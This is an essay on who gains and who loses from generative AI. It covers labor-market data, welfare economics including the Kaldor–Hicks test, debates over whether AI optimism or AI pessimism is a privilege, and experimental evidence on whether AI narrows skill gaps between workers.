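# Who gains from AI and who bears its costs

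## How AI's gains and costs reach people

Generative AI, software that writes, summarizes, translates and programs on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It runs in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. Its benefits and burdens often go to different people. An office worker may finish a report an hour early with software running in a distant data center, while a household near that data center, or near the power plant that supplies it, may have no use for the software.

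### How gains arrive

The most direct gain is time. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey in which American workers estimate how many hours generative AI saved them. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the saving at 2.2% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week, up from 1.6% about two years before. These figures are workers' own guesses, and workers gain from a saved hour only if their employer does not fill it with something else.

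Saved time can also lead to higher pay, depending largely on demand, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. If customers want more of what a faster workforce can produce, the firm has reason to keep its people and perhaps pay them more. If they don't, the firm can make the same amount with fewer people. The effect on pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. When AI does the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so pay tends to rise while employment falls. When AI does the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay tends to fall while employment grows.

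AI's gains also reach people through profits. Companies that sell AI or use it to cut their costs may earn more, and that gain goes to their owners. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of 1,291 studies, reports that most research on the question predicts AI will shift income from workers to owners of capital. Ownership in the United States is very uneven. The top 20% of earners hold 87% of stocks and mutual funds, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by Fortune (2026). The bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1% in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

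According to the Morgan Stanley figures, the top fifth of earners hold $49.8 trillion in equities and earn $8.3 trillion a year from labor, so a 10% rise in share prices brings them the equivalent of 60% of a year's pay. The bottom 40% hold $1.7 trillion in equities and earn $1.8 trillion a year from labor, so the same rise brings them about 9% of a year's pay. Households also lose wealth when share prices fall. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) warned that a reversal could be painful.

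Finally, people gain when a service becomes cheap or free. Economists call the difference between the most a person would pay for something and the price they pay consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it for chatbots by using online choice experiments to find out how much money American adults would want to give up AI tools for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, also called *What is generative AI worth?*, put the annual figure at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. But the median in March was only $11.40 a month, so a fairly small group of heavy users accounts for most of the total.

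### How costs arrive

*Displacement* can mean that workers lose their jobs because AI does the work, or that new workers find fewer openings for the same reason. The two feel very different to the people involved. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. The people who lose out are then applicants who never worked there and may never learn why the job did not exist.

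Employers in the United States seem so far to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found this pattern in payroll records, with few signs of extra departures. They stress that it does not prove AI was the cause. Unemployment figures can miss this kind of loss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pointed out in a March 2026 study of the labor market that many young people who fail to find a first job have no previous occupation for a survey to record, and some stop looking.

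A worker who keeps her job can still lose income if AI slows her raises. This cost is hard to see because it is money she never received. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found AI's effects mainly in employment and not yet in base pay, though base pay excludes bonuses and company shares.

Other costs come from the machines that run AI. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a large new data center may spread part of the expense over all its customers, both households and businesses. Gas plants that supply data centers pollute the air that people downwind breathe. Cooling can draw on the same water that a town uses. Air pollution is the standard example of an *external cost*, one that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller, so the price of the software does not reflect it.

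The studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed found that data centers are often in regions short of water, where they compete with local communities for water and electricity. The review also found harm further up the supply chain, among the poorly paid people who label data and moderate content, many of them women and workers in poorer countries. Only about 1% of the 768 studies of human well-being in the review dealt with the effects of building and running the computers. The review covered work only up to the end of 2024, so this count misses much of the more recent research. Even so, the share is small enough that a shortage of measured harm near data centers is only weak evidence that they do little harm.

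### What exposure measures

Forecasts about jobs usually start from *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that researchers observe it doing. Researchers usually take each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task on whether an AI system could at least halve the time the task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system can do this alone, ½ if it would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

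Suppose a clerk spends half her time on tasks that score 1, three tenths on tasks that score ½, and the rest on tasks that score 0. Her exposure is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × ½) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.65. This does not mean that 65% of clerks will lose their jobs. Mouchel and colleagues say that exposure is not a measure of displacement or adoption, or a forecast of wages. The score also depends on how much credit to give a speed-up that requires further software. The ½ is a judgment that no data can settle. Setting it to 0 lowers the clerk's exposure to 0.50, and setting it to 1 raises it to 0.80. In Mouchel and colleagues' index, this choice alone determines whether the number of exposed workers is above or below that of the standard 2023 benchmark.

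Measures of observed exposure are based on how people already use AI. Anthropic counts a task only if AI could in theory do it and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude users' activity covered 33%. The lower figure is based on one company's customers, so it is weak evidence about people who use other products.

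Neither number measures whether AI replaces the worker or assists her. *Automating use* means AI does a task in the worker's place, and *complementary use*, also called augmentation, means it helps her do the task. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude this way in its March 2026 *Economic Index* report. A user who gives an instruction and takes the result is automating, while one who asks Claude to check her draft or explain a concept is augmenting. The same task can be done either way. The distinction appears to matter for jobs, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines in occupations where AI use is mostly automating, and flat or rising employment where it is mostly complementary. Still, a tool that only helps each worker go faster can leave a firm with more workers than it needs if demand stays the same.

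### Improvement with and without compensation

When some people gain from AI and others lose, it is not obvious what it would mean for AI to make society better off. The strictest standard is the *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Nobody would have reason to vote against such a change, but few real policies or technologies qualify.

By the 1930s most economists had given up on adding up happiness, as nineteenth-century utilitarians had hoped to do, because nobody knew how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 to avoid this problem. A change passes the *Kaldor–Hicks test* if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was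 Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Repeal counted as an improvement if the bread buyers could have fully compensated the landowners and still gained.

The test asks only whether the winners could compensate the losers, without requiring them to do so. Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was a political question on which economists had no special authority. If the winners pay in full, the change becomes a Pareto improvement; otherwise some people are still worse off, however large the total gain. The test also measures gains and losses in money, so a dollar that a dismissed clerk loses counts the same as a dollar that a wealthy shareholder gains.

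The test also has a logical problem. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. He proposed requiring that the change pass and its reversal fail. Paul Samuelson later argued that even this was too weak, because it compares particular outcomes and ignores all the other ways of dividing the goods. Cost-benefit studies normally avoid the problem by assuming that relative prices stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a new bridge but less so for a technology that might change the price of whole categories of work, and that brings more office services but somewhat less clean air.

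### An invented example: 100 clerks

A hypothetical firm employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year each. Its customers pay it $5 million a year, which just covers the payroll, its only expense. The firm then rents an AI tool for $100,000 a year that saves each clerk 10% of her time. The time saved equals the work of ten clerks, worth $500,000 a year at their wages. Who receives that value depends on what the firm does next.

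| What the firm does | Clerks | Owners | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens hours at the same pay | Each gains four hours a week | Lose $100,000 | No change |
| Raises output at the old price | No change | Gain about $456,000 | Get more service and pay for it |
| Cuts ten posts | Ten lose their pay until they find work; ninety see no change | Gain $400,000 | No change |
| Lowers prices by 8% and sells more | No change | Roughly break even | Save $400,000 on what they bought before |

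If the clerks work shorter hours at the same pay, they get all the gains and the owners pay for the tool. The two sides could agree that each clerk gives up $1,000 a year. The owners would then lose nothing, and each clerk would get some 200 free hours at a cost of $5 each, a fifth of her hourly wage. If the firm instead cut pay in proportion to hours, each clerk would lose $5,000 a year and the owners would gain $400,000.

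Raising output and lowering prices both work only if customers buy more. Since 90 hours of work now achieve what 100 did, the full staff can produce about 11% more. The firm has to sell that extra service, either at the old price or, as in the last row, by cutting the price 8%. The price cut may draw some of the new business from rival firms, whose clerks then have less to do. If the firm cannot sell the extra service, it can recover the cost of the tool only by cutting payroll.

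Suppose each of the ten dismissed clerks finds an equally good job after six months, having lost $25,000. Together they have lost $250,000, and the owners have gained $400,000. The owners could repay them in full and keep $150,000, so the change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, but it is a Pareto improvement only if the owners actually pay. If the clerks were out of work for a whole year, they would lose $500,000, and the change would fail even the weaker Kaldor–Hicks test on that year's figures. If the firm instead waited for ten clerks to retire and did not replace them, the loss would fall on ten people it would otherwise have hired, whom nobody can identify.

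The tool also affects people near the power plant, which stands in another county and burns gas to supply the data center where the tool runs. If this firm's share of the exhaust costs nearby families $20,000 a year in illness and missed work, they lose that amount in every row of the table, though they have no dealings with the firm. Even if the firm raises output, keeps all its clerks and satisfies its customers, the result is not a Pareto improvement. It easily passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because $20,000 is small beside $456,000, but the families still receive nothing.

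Some people conclude from this division that optimism about AI is a privilege of those whose income, seniority or address protects them from its costs. Others answer that AI benefits the poorest people most, because it gives them help that better-off people could always buy. Still others think the division can be changed by using taxes, electricity rates and public spending to share the gains with those who would otherwise lose.

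## The view that optimism about AI is a privilege

The web developer Josh Collinsworth (2025), in *AI optimism is a class privilege*, argues that people can be enthusiastic about AI only if they feel safe from what it does to others. Many colleagues he respected were far more impressed with AI than he was, though they saw the same technology and results. He concluded that they expect to benefit from AI rather than be harmed by it.

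He defines an *AI optimist* as someone who is excited about AI as it is now and in the near term, and not very worried about its downsides. He uses AI himself, mostly to complete lines of code, and sometimes to make reference images or compensate for a color vision deficiency. He also acknowledges his own "substantial privileges". He says his objections have little to do with how well AI works.

The suspicion is older than Collinsworth's essay. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for "techno-optimism", the belief that technology and markets can solve every material problem. The left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* replied with *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In*, which draws on Voltaire's *Candide* (1759), in which a tutor insists that every disaster is for the best. Voltaire thought this kind of optimism made people indifferent to suffering,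 and that only sheltered young aristocrats could find it plausible. Collinsworth directs the same suspicion at ordinary office workers who like a new tool.

### How the argument runs

Collinsworth first argues that nobody could feel enthusiastic about a threat to their own livelihood, so anyone enthusiastic about AI must believe their own job is secure. That is easier to believe for people who are senior, well known in their field or in management than for contractors, or for juniors and interns, since firms are hiring so few beginners. Artists and writers have seen clients' money go to software that, in his view, plagiarized their work.

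Collinsworth then applies the same reasoning to other harms. An optimist must believe that chatbots will drive other people to psychosis or suicide, but not her or her family, which suggests good mental health and people to lean on. She must also believe that data centers will harm other neighborhoods and that she won't be a victim of cloned voices, propaganda or a biased facial recognition system. These beliefs come more easily to someone with money, social standing or a home in a safe area, which is why he calls optimism a privilege. Some users answer that they do no harm with AI themselves and simply enjoy its benefits, but he replies that this is what privilege means.

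Optimists often say AI will become cheaper, cleaner and more accurate. Collinsworth answers that cheaper and faster AI would make many of the harms worse, since it helps swindlers as much as anyone. He also doesn't expect workers to receive the gains. He says someone who becomes twice as productive gets twice the workload, probably because the firm has just laid off a colleague, and the profit goes to those above her. A few huge companies control the models, and they readily lay off their own staff. His hardest point to answer is that even if the better future arrives, other people have to put up with the harms until then.

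He accepts that AI has good uses, including for disabled people. But he thinks society can keep those uses without accepting all the others.

### Three claims in one title

The essay combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The *distribution claim* is that AI mainly benefits people who are already well placed and mainly harms people who are not. The *psychological claim* is that this split explains who is optimistic. The *moral claim* is that optimism involves disregarding the people who are harmed.

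The distribution claim could be true even if the other two are false. Suppose the harms do fall on junior staff and on families near power plants, but enthusiasm for AI depends on temperament or on how much a person has used the tools. Optimists would be as common among people who lose from AI as among those who gain, and you could not infer someone's income from her enthusiasm.

The psychological claim could hold even if AI harmed different people, because people can feel safe and be wrong. A senior lawyer might welcome AI because she is sure no software could do her job, and then lose her practice to it. In a thread about the essay that ragall (2026) started on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, abeppu argued that senior people should not feel secure either, because AI lowers the perceived value of expertise. Collinsworth argues that an optimist must believe she is safe, and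 quickly concludes that she is almost certainly not a junior and probably not a contractor. That conclusion follows only if people judge their own risks fairly accurately.

The moral claim can be true of someone without privilege. A poor man who loves what AI does for him and doesn't care about the family beside the power plant is disregarding others. A well-paid programmer might enjoy AI because her salary shelters her, know this, and campaign for a tax on AI companies to compensate people who lose their jobs. The distribution and psychological claims would be true of her, but the moral claim would not. Collinsworth writes that to focus on AI's benefits to yourself, "you're forced to ignore its costs to others." This seems to be the weakest step in the essay's argument, because people often like a thing and also want the damage it does to be limited or paid for, as drivers do when they support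 limits on exhaust fumes.

Researchers can test the distribution claim with records of jobs, pay, electricity bills and pollution, and the psychological claim with surveys. Data alone can't settle the moral claim, which depends on what people owe each other. Collinsworth says optimism *requires* some privilege, which a single enthusiast without any would disprove. The weaker psychological claim, that privilege makes optimism *easier*, could be true even if there were many such enthusiasts.

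### Who decides what AI is for

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with James Robinson, give the distribution claim a firmer basis than Collinsworth does. In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), they criticize what they call the *productivity bandwagon*, the belief that higher productivity raises everyone's wages. Productivity usually means average output per worker, but a firm deciding whether to hire considers *marginal productivity*, the amount that one more worker would add to output.

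Average output per worker can rise without an increase in what an additional worker would add. Suppose ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day, or 100 each. The firm then buys machines that pack the same 1,000 boxes with two people overseeing them. Average output rises to 500 boxes per worker, but a third person would add almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to hire one or to raise pay. Workers do better when technology adds to what each of them can contribute, as more precise tools do for car mechanics, and better still when it creates new tasks. Henry Ford's factories automated a lot of work, but they also needed designers, machine operators and clerks.

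The outcome therefore depends on which tools companies build and buy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, explain why these choices lean toward automation. Managers may automate to weaken a union, or to avoid paying extra to workers who are hard to replace. They may do so even if total output falls, as long as managers and shareholders end up with more. The leading AI companies already specialize in selling automation, and much of the field regards machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal. The US tax code also taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software. Workers as a group have little say in these decisions.

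Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "vision oligarchy" for elites whose prestige lets them influence how people think about technology and so shape economic rules in their own favor, according to a review of their book *Power and Progress* in The Irish Times (2023). If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the optimism of well-placed people influences which tools get built, as incentives do.

Neither economist, though, treats enthusiasm for technology as a moral failing. Acemoglu and colleagues say that automation is not immoral, and that it let people with diabetes measure their own blood glucose cheaply. They think AI could make workers' skills more valuable, for example by advising an electrician on a difficult repair. In an interview for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu called for more discussion of AI's "unequalizing roles" but had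 no patience for people who see oppressors and oppressed everywhere.

Critics doubt that anyone can steer technology to benefit workers. The economist Joshua Gans says he does not know what "pro-worker AI" is, even after reading the proposal. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that millions of business decisions determine what technology does to jobs, and that no plan from Washington can replace them. A reviewer for the Independent Institute adds that special interests could capture any such policy. Governments may well steer technology badly, but these objections do not show that workers will share the gains if nobody steers it.

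The worry about special interests is also central to *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, a July 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They think communities have good reasons to oppose data centers, which use local resources and create very few jobs, but they regard the buildings as a small part of the problem. They think AI companies want to capture the value that entire industries create, from software to legal services, and would rather argue about construction than about that ambition.

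Schneier and Sanders add that local opposition tends to fail against well-funded projects. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. Schneier and Sanders therefore want wider measures: state regulation, a tax on AI computing, limits on corporate money in politics, and AI systems under public control. They are guessing at motives when they describe what the companies would prefer to argue about. But concern about concentrated power is widespread. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports it among lawmakers of both parties.

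If this argument is right and AI companies take over much of software, law and management, many of the comfortable professionals in Collinsworth's essay will lose too. The main divide would then be between the owners of AI and everyone else, including both senior and junior staff.

### Premises that events have overtaken

Collinsworth wrote in December 2025 that language models were approaching their realistic ceiling, and that it was unreasonable to expect them to develop "presently impossible capabilities". He was wrong about this. The research group METR measures the length of task a model can complete on half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to the writer Philipp Dubach, the figure was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months after the essay appeared.

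He also doubted that AI makes people more productive, and cited evidence that it slows them down while making them feel faster. METR had found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be a small slowdown. But they probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers left some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that its data are very weak evidence about how much.

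Other premises were overstated from the start. Payroll records show that US employers have been hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, not that "nobody is hiring juniors". Collinsworth also says that most utopian visions of AI depend on its being sentient, but they don't have to, since a system could design a useful drug without feeling anything.

These corrections weaken his case against the optimists' forecasts more than they weaken his main argument. More capable AI offers larger benefits, but it can also replace more people and produce more convincing fakes. Accepting that AI is more capable also helps him avoid an objection from the Hacker News commenter tptacek, who complained that pessimists have to "pick a lane". In tptacek's view, AI that can displace workers across whole industries must be very useful, so pessimists can't also claim that it isn't much use.

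Acemoglu and Johnson use the term *so-so automation* for technology that is good enough to replace people but does little for anyone else. Self-checkout machines, for example, replace cashiers mainly by making customers do the scanning. Groceries get hardly any cheaper, so shoppers have little extra money to spend on things that would create jobs elsewhere. This worry may fade as AI improves, because large productivity gains can create work in other industries, as the growth of car manufacturing did in oil and steel. Workers would still lose if AI could do the new jobs too.

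### Does the origin of a belief matter?

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. A comfortable person may be right that AI does more good than harm, just as a chemist employed by a drug company may be right that the company's drug works.

The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight it deserves. If a senior manager would be cheerful about AI whether or not it hurt other people, her cheerfulness is no evidence that it does not hurt them. The same goes for an illustrator who has lost half his clients, since he would probably be gloomy even if AI were a great benefit overall. Collinsworth himself says many pessimists see AI as a threat to themselves and to what they care about. So the psychological claim, if true, is a reason to discount everyone's mood and look directly at the gains and harms.

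### Looms, cars and the internet

Critics made similar complaints about earlier technologies that most people now value. In the thread that ragall started, nomdep wrote that mechanized looms ruined weavers, cars brought pollution and traffic deaths, and the internet damaged newspapers and local shops. He accepted that these harms were real and unevenly spread, but thought the critics had missed the longer trend of more people gaining access to books, music, transport and information. Belshaw, in *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, is less patient with such critics and suspects that many people who complain about chatbots would have warned about the internet in the 1990s.

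*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024) explains why the looms are a poor example for this purpose. Machines for spinning cotton came first, in the late eighteenth century. They displaced spinners, but cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that many of the displaced spinners moved into weaving. Many economists concluded that machinery would always create new work for the people it displaced. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor.

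Then power looms took over the weaving, and the weavers had no other trade of similar size to move into. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his main book, saying that his opinion had changed considerably. The spinning machines had created plenty of new work, but the power looms that followed within a few decades in the same industry did not. Someone who dismissed worries about the power loom in 1800 because the spinning machines had turned out well would have been wrong for the rest of most weavers' lives.

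Workers did eventually share in the gains, so Collinsworth goes too far when he says that new technology has never freed them. But besides the machines, Acemoglu and Johnson credit new kinds of work, wider voting rights, and trade unions that had gained the power to negotiate. In the case of cars, New York demolished houses and split neighborhoods to build highways, but residents pushed back and stopped some of the later projects. If past technologies turned out well partly because people complained about them, those earlier complaints are a bad reason to ignore complaints about AI.

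Other commenters on Hacker News thought AI might be worse than earlier waves of automation, because it could affect many occupations at once and leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move to. That is possible, though another replied that AI was unlikely to be a bigger change than the automation of manufacturing. In any case, the distribution claim holds for the short run even if nomdep is right, because the people who benefited from cheap cloth in 1860 were mostly not the weavers who had lost their living in 1815.

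### Optimism on behalf of others

Collinsworth asks how anyone could be enthusiastic about a threat to their own livelihood. A junior engineer called isahers replied in the same thread that he expects AI to take his job and also to do "incredible good for the world". If he means it, a person can be enthusiastic about what AI will do for other people without believing that their own job is safe.

It is better to accept an optimistic junior engineer as an exception to the claim and ask how common such people are, though we can't learn that from one forum comment. He probably has skills and prospects that a call center worker lacks, but if that makes him privileged, then nearly everyone is privileged compared with somebody, and no optimist could count as evidence against the claim.

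His case also bears on the moral claim, because he is willing to accept harm to himself, which is different from accepting it for a stranger. Most optimists who look forward to better medicine or cheaper legal advice are accepting harm to strangers, such as the clerk who will lose her job. But people who want to hold AI back are also deciding for strangers, including the patient who might have had a better diagnosis. So nomdep turned the charge of privilege against Collinsworth himself. Someone who already has good doctors, lawyers and schools, he wrote, may not feel how urgently other people need a tool that could offer them the same help.

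## The view that AI helps people who have least

Nomdep's reply to Collinsworth reflects a wider view that AI most benefits people who could never afford expert help. Supporters of this view include disabled people and scholars of poorer countries, and some of them call pessimism about AI a privilege.

### Help that used to cost money

Shawn Murinko, a civil rights attorney, has cerebral palsy and uses a power wheelchair. In law school he sometimes could not turn the pages of his casebooks, and he got through because his professors let him use online databases instead. In *How AI Gave Me Access*, Murinko (2026) writes that AI lets him read and summarize complex material without that physical struggle: "For people like me, AI is not a luxury. It is a lifeline." He takes fears about jobs, art and energy use seriously, and he wants public funding for accessible technology so that others get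 the same help.

*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes one hopeful scenario in which AI "may democratize capability itself", giving millions of people the tutoring, coaching and programming help that once required wealth, an exceptional education or a mentor. The academic Susan Pickard (2026) writes that her late-night exchanges with a chatbot remind her of the intense individual feedback she had from college tutors as an undergraduate, which very few students anywhere receive.

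The argument is even stronger where professionals are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Africa*, an essay from the Toyin Falola Network, describes a future with AI tutors for packed classrooms and AI health care in Nigeria, where a single doctor may treat more than 5,000 patients. If the alternative is no tutor or doctor, AI can be worth having even when it is worse than a good professional. But AI that confidently gives wrong medical advice may be no better than having no doctor.

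### Pessimism as a privilege

The anthropologist Payal Arora, of Utrecht University, has developed this claim at length. In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) argues that the West suffers from "pessimism paralysis" about digital technology, while young people in poorer countries are hopeful. She attributes the difference to what people have to lose. People in comfortable jobs see mainly what AI might take away, while those who face joblessness and corruption every day have more reason to try a new tool.

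Arora's essay *A Tech-Optimist Global South* describes health workers in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, who use AI-guided diagnostic tools on smartphones, and an AI monsoon forecast that helped 38 million Indian farmers decide what and when to plant. Arora harshly criticizes Westerners who want to protect poor people from companies whose products they use themselves. At one conference she asked a room of self-declared Marxists which of them avoided Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, and nobody raised a hand.

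Arora lives in Amsterdam and has advised Google, so she is partly speaking for other people. Her own account also shows that privilege can't be the only source of pessimism. In the interview *'Fear is a privilege'* (Abdelsattar, 2025), she says many women stay offline because of deepfake pornography and online misogyny, and she calls their reluctance rational. These women live in the societies she describes as hopeful, and they are wary because they are vulnerable.

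Disabled people have had a similar argument. In 2024 the organizers of National Novel Writing Month, a yearly challenge to write 50,000 words in November, said that "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones" and that some writers need outside help to reach their goals. 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is 'Classist and Ableist'* reported that participants were furious and that the novelist Daniel José Older resigned from the group's writers board. Aftermath's *You Don't Need AI To Write A Novel* argued that AI "isn't a privilege issue". In Authors Publish (2024), a writer with profound disabilities described earning a living from writing for a decade with the help of computers, spell check and training designed for people who have lost their dominant arm.

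The essay *Cognitive Wheelchairs* takes the organizers' side in a much angrier tone. It describes chatbots as a necessity for people with attention deficit disorder and a painful connective tissue condition, because the software breaks large tasks into small steps. It argues that critics who call this lazy mistake the ability to sit down and focus for a virtue when it is a "biological luxury". That is a fair reply to anyone who shames individual users. But disabled people can find it harder to get this help. In research for the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), more disabled than nondisabled participants reported accessibility barriers when learning to use AI.

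*Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* argues that if AI's benefits go mainly to people who are less well off, then opposing it on aesthetic grounds is classist, much like opposing factory goods because they undercut luxury craftsmen. This argument doesn't apply to other kinds of opposition, such as a family's objection to the exhaust from a gas plant.

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque agrees that refusing AI is a privilege, but for a different reason. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Mind One's Own* (2026), she uses the term *analog privilege* for the power of elites to decide how much to use AI in their work. Entry-level workers have less choice, and she argues that handing their thinking to AI stunts their professional growth. Her argument implies that the ability to refuse is valuable because AI harms people who can't, while Arora's implies that the privileged lose little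 by refusing because they don't need the help. Which of them is right depends on what AI does for its weaker users.

### The early experiments

Several early studies found that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them, an effect called *leveling*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports in its research review that the gain was roughly 30% to 34% for novices and less skilled agents and small for the most experienced.

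*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) reports that new agents who used the AI assistant reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten, and that fewer of them quit. This is probably because the software passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an online writing experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Everyone completed one assignment unaided, and a random half could then use ChatGPT for the next. ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40% and raised the rated quality of their work by 18%. The weakest writers with ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it. The best writers still scored highest and mainly got faster.

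Studies of 758 management consultants and 4,867 software developers found the same pattern. But apart from the support agents, most of these people worked in well-paid professions, and even a below-average consultant at Boston Consulting Group is not among the people who have least.

### What later studies found

Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina to see whether leveling extends to people with less schooling. Each participant had to read an email from an imaginary boss, work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business, and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

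Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a lead of that size puts the average member of the more educated group ahead of about 71% of the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to about 0.14, about a quarter of its original size.

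Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI earlier did slightly better than those who had not, which is some evidence against Lévesque's worry, at least over 20 minutes. They still scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated AI users. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task regardless of their own effort, but they did much better afterward only if they had also worked at it. Everyone in the study had a computer and belonged to a survey panel, so it provides no evidence about people without either.

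AI can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers partly by making the strongest do worse. In an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI in Action*) randomly gave some customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customers' ratings rose most for the agents with the lowest earlier ratings. For the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. These agents were handling several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted their routine.

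Other studies find that AI widens gaps. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but it helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling.

The Kenyan result poses a problem for the view that AI helps people who have least, because the entrepreneurs in the study are the kind of users its supporters have in mind. One possible reason for the difference is that a support agent receives a suggested answer to a problem the customer has already described, while an entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and which advice suits her business. AI can supply missing knowledge, but a user with poor judgment may follow the wrong suggestion. The evidence that AI narrows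 gaps in performance is stronger for well-defined tasks than for tasks in general.

### Autor's case for spreading expertise

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, argues that AI could rebuild the American middle class. He starts from the premise that expertise commands a high wage when a task requires it and few people have it. In 2022 the median air traffic controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, although both prevent collisions. Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but few crossing guards could direct air traffic.

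In Autor's account, computers made this kind of inequality worse. They were good at following explicit rules, so they took over the work of many clerks and production workers. They also gave doctors, lawyers and managers easier access to information, which made their judgment more valuable. AI learns from examples and can help with judgment, so Autor thinks it could let people with less elite training make some decisions that only top professionals make now. Their jobs would improve, and health care, education and legal help would get cheaper.

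Autor's main example, nurse practitioners, does not involve AI. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree that lets them diagnose patients and prescribe medicine, which only doctors used to do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Electronic records helped them make good decisions, but a better tool would not have been enough without permission to use it. Autor gives most of the credit to new training programs, certification and a long fight with the doctors' lobby over the rules.

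Autor also thinks users need a foundation to build on. A trained electrician can learn an unfamiliar repair from a video, while an amateur who tries to replace a fuse box that way may start a fire. His argument is narrower than Arora's or Murinko's because he thinks AI could help people with some training, such as nurses, more than people with none. He calls his argument a claim about what is attainable, "not a forecast".

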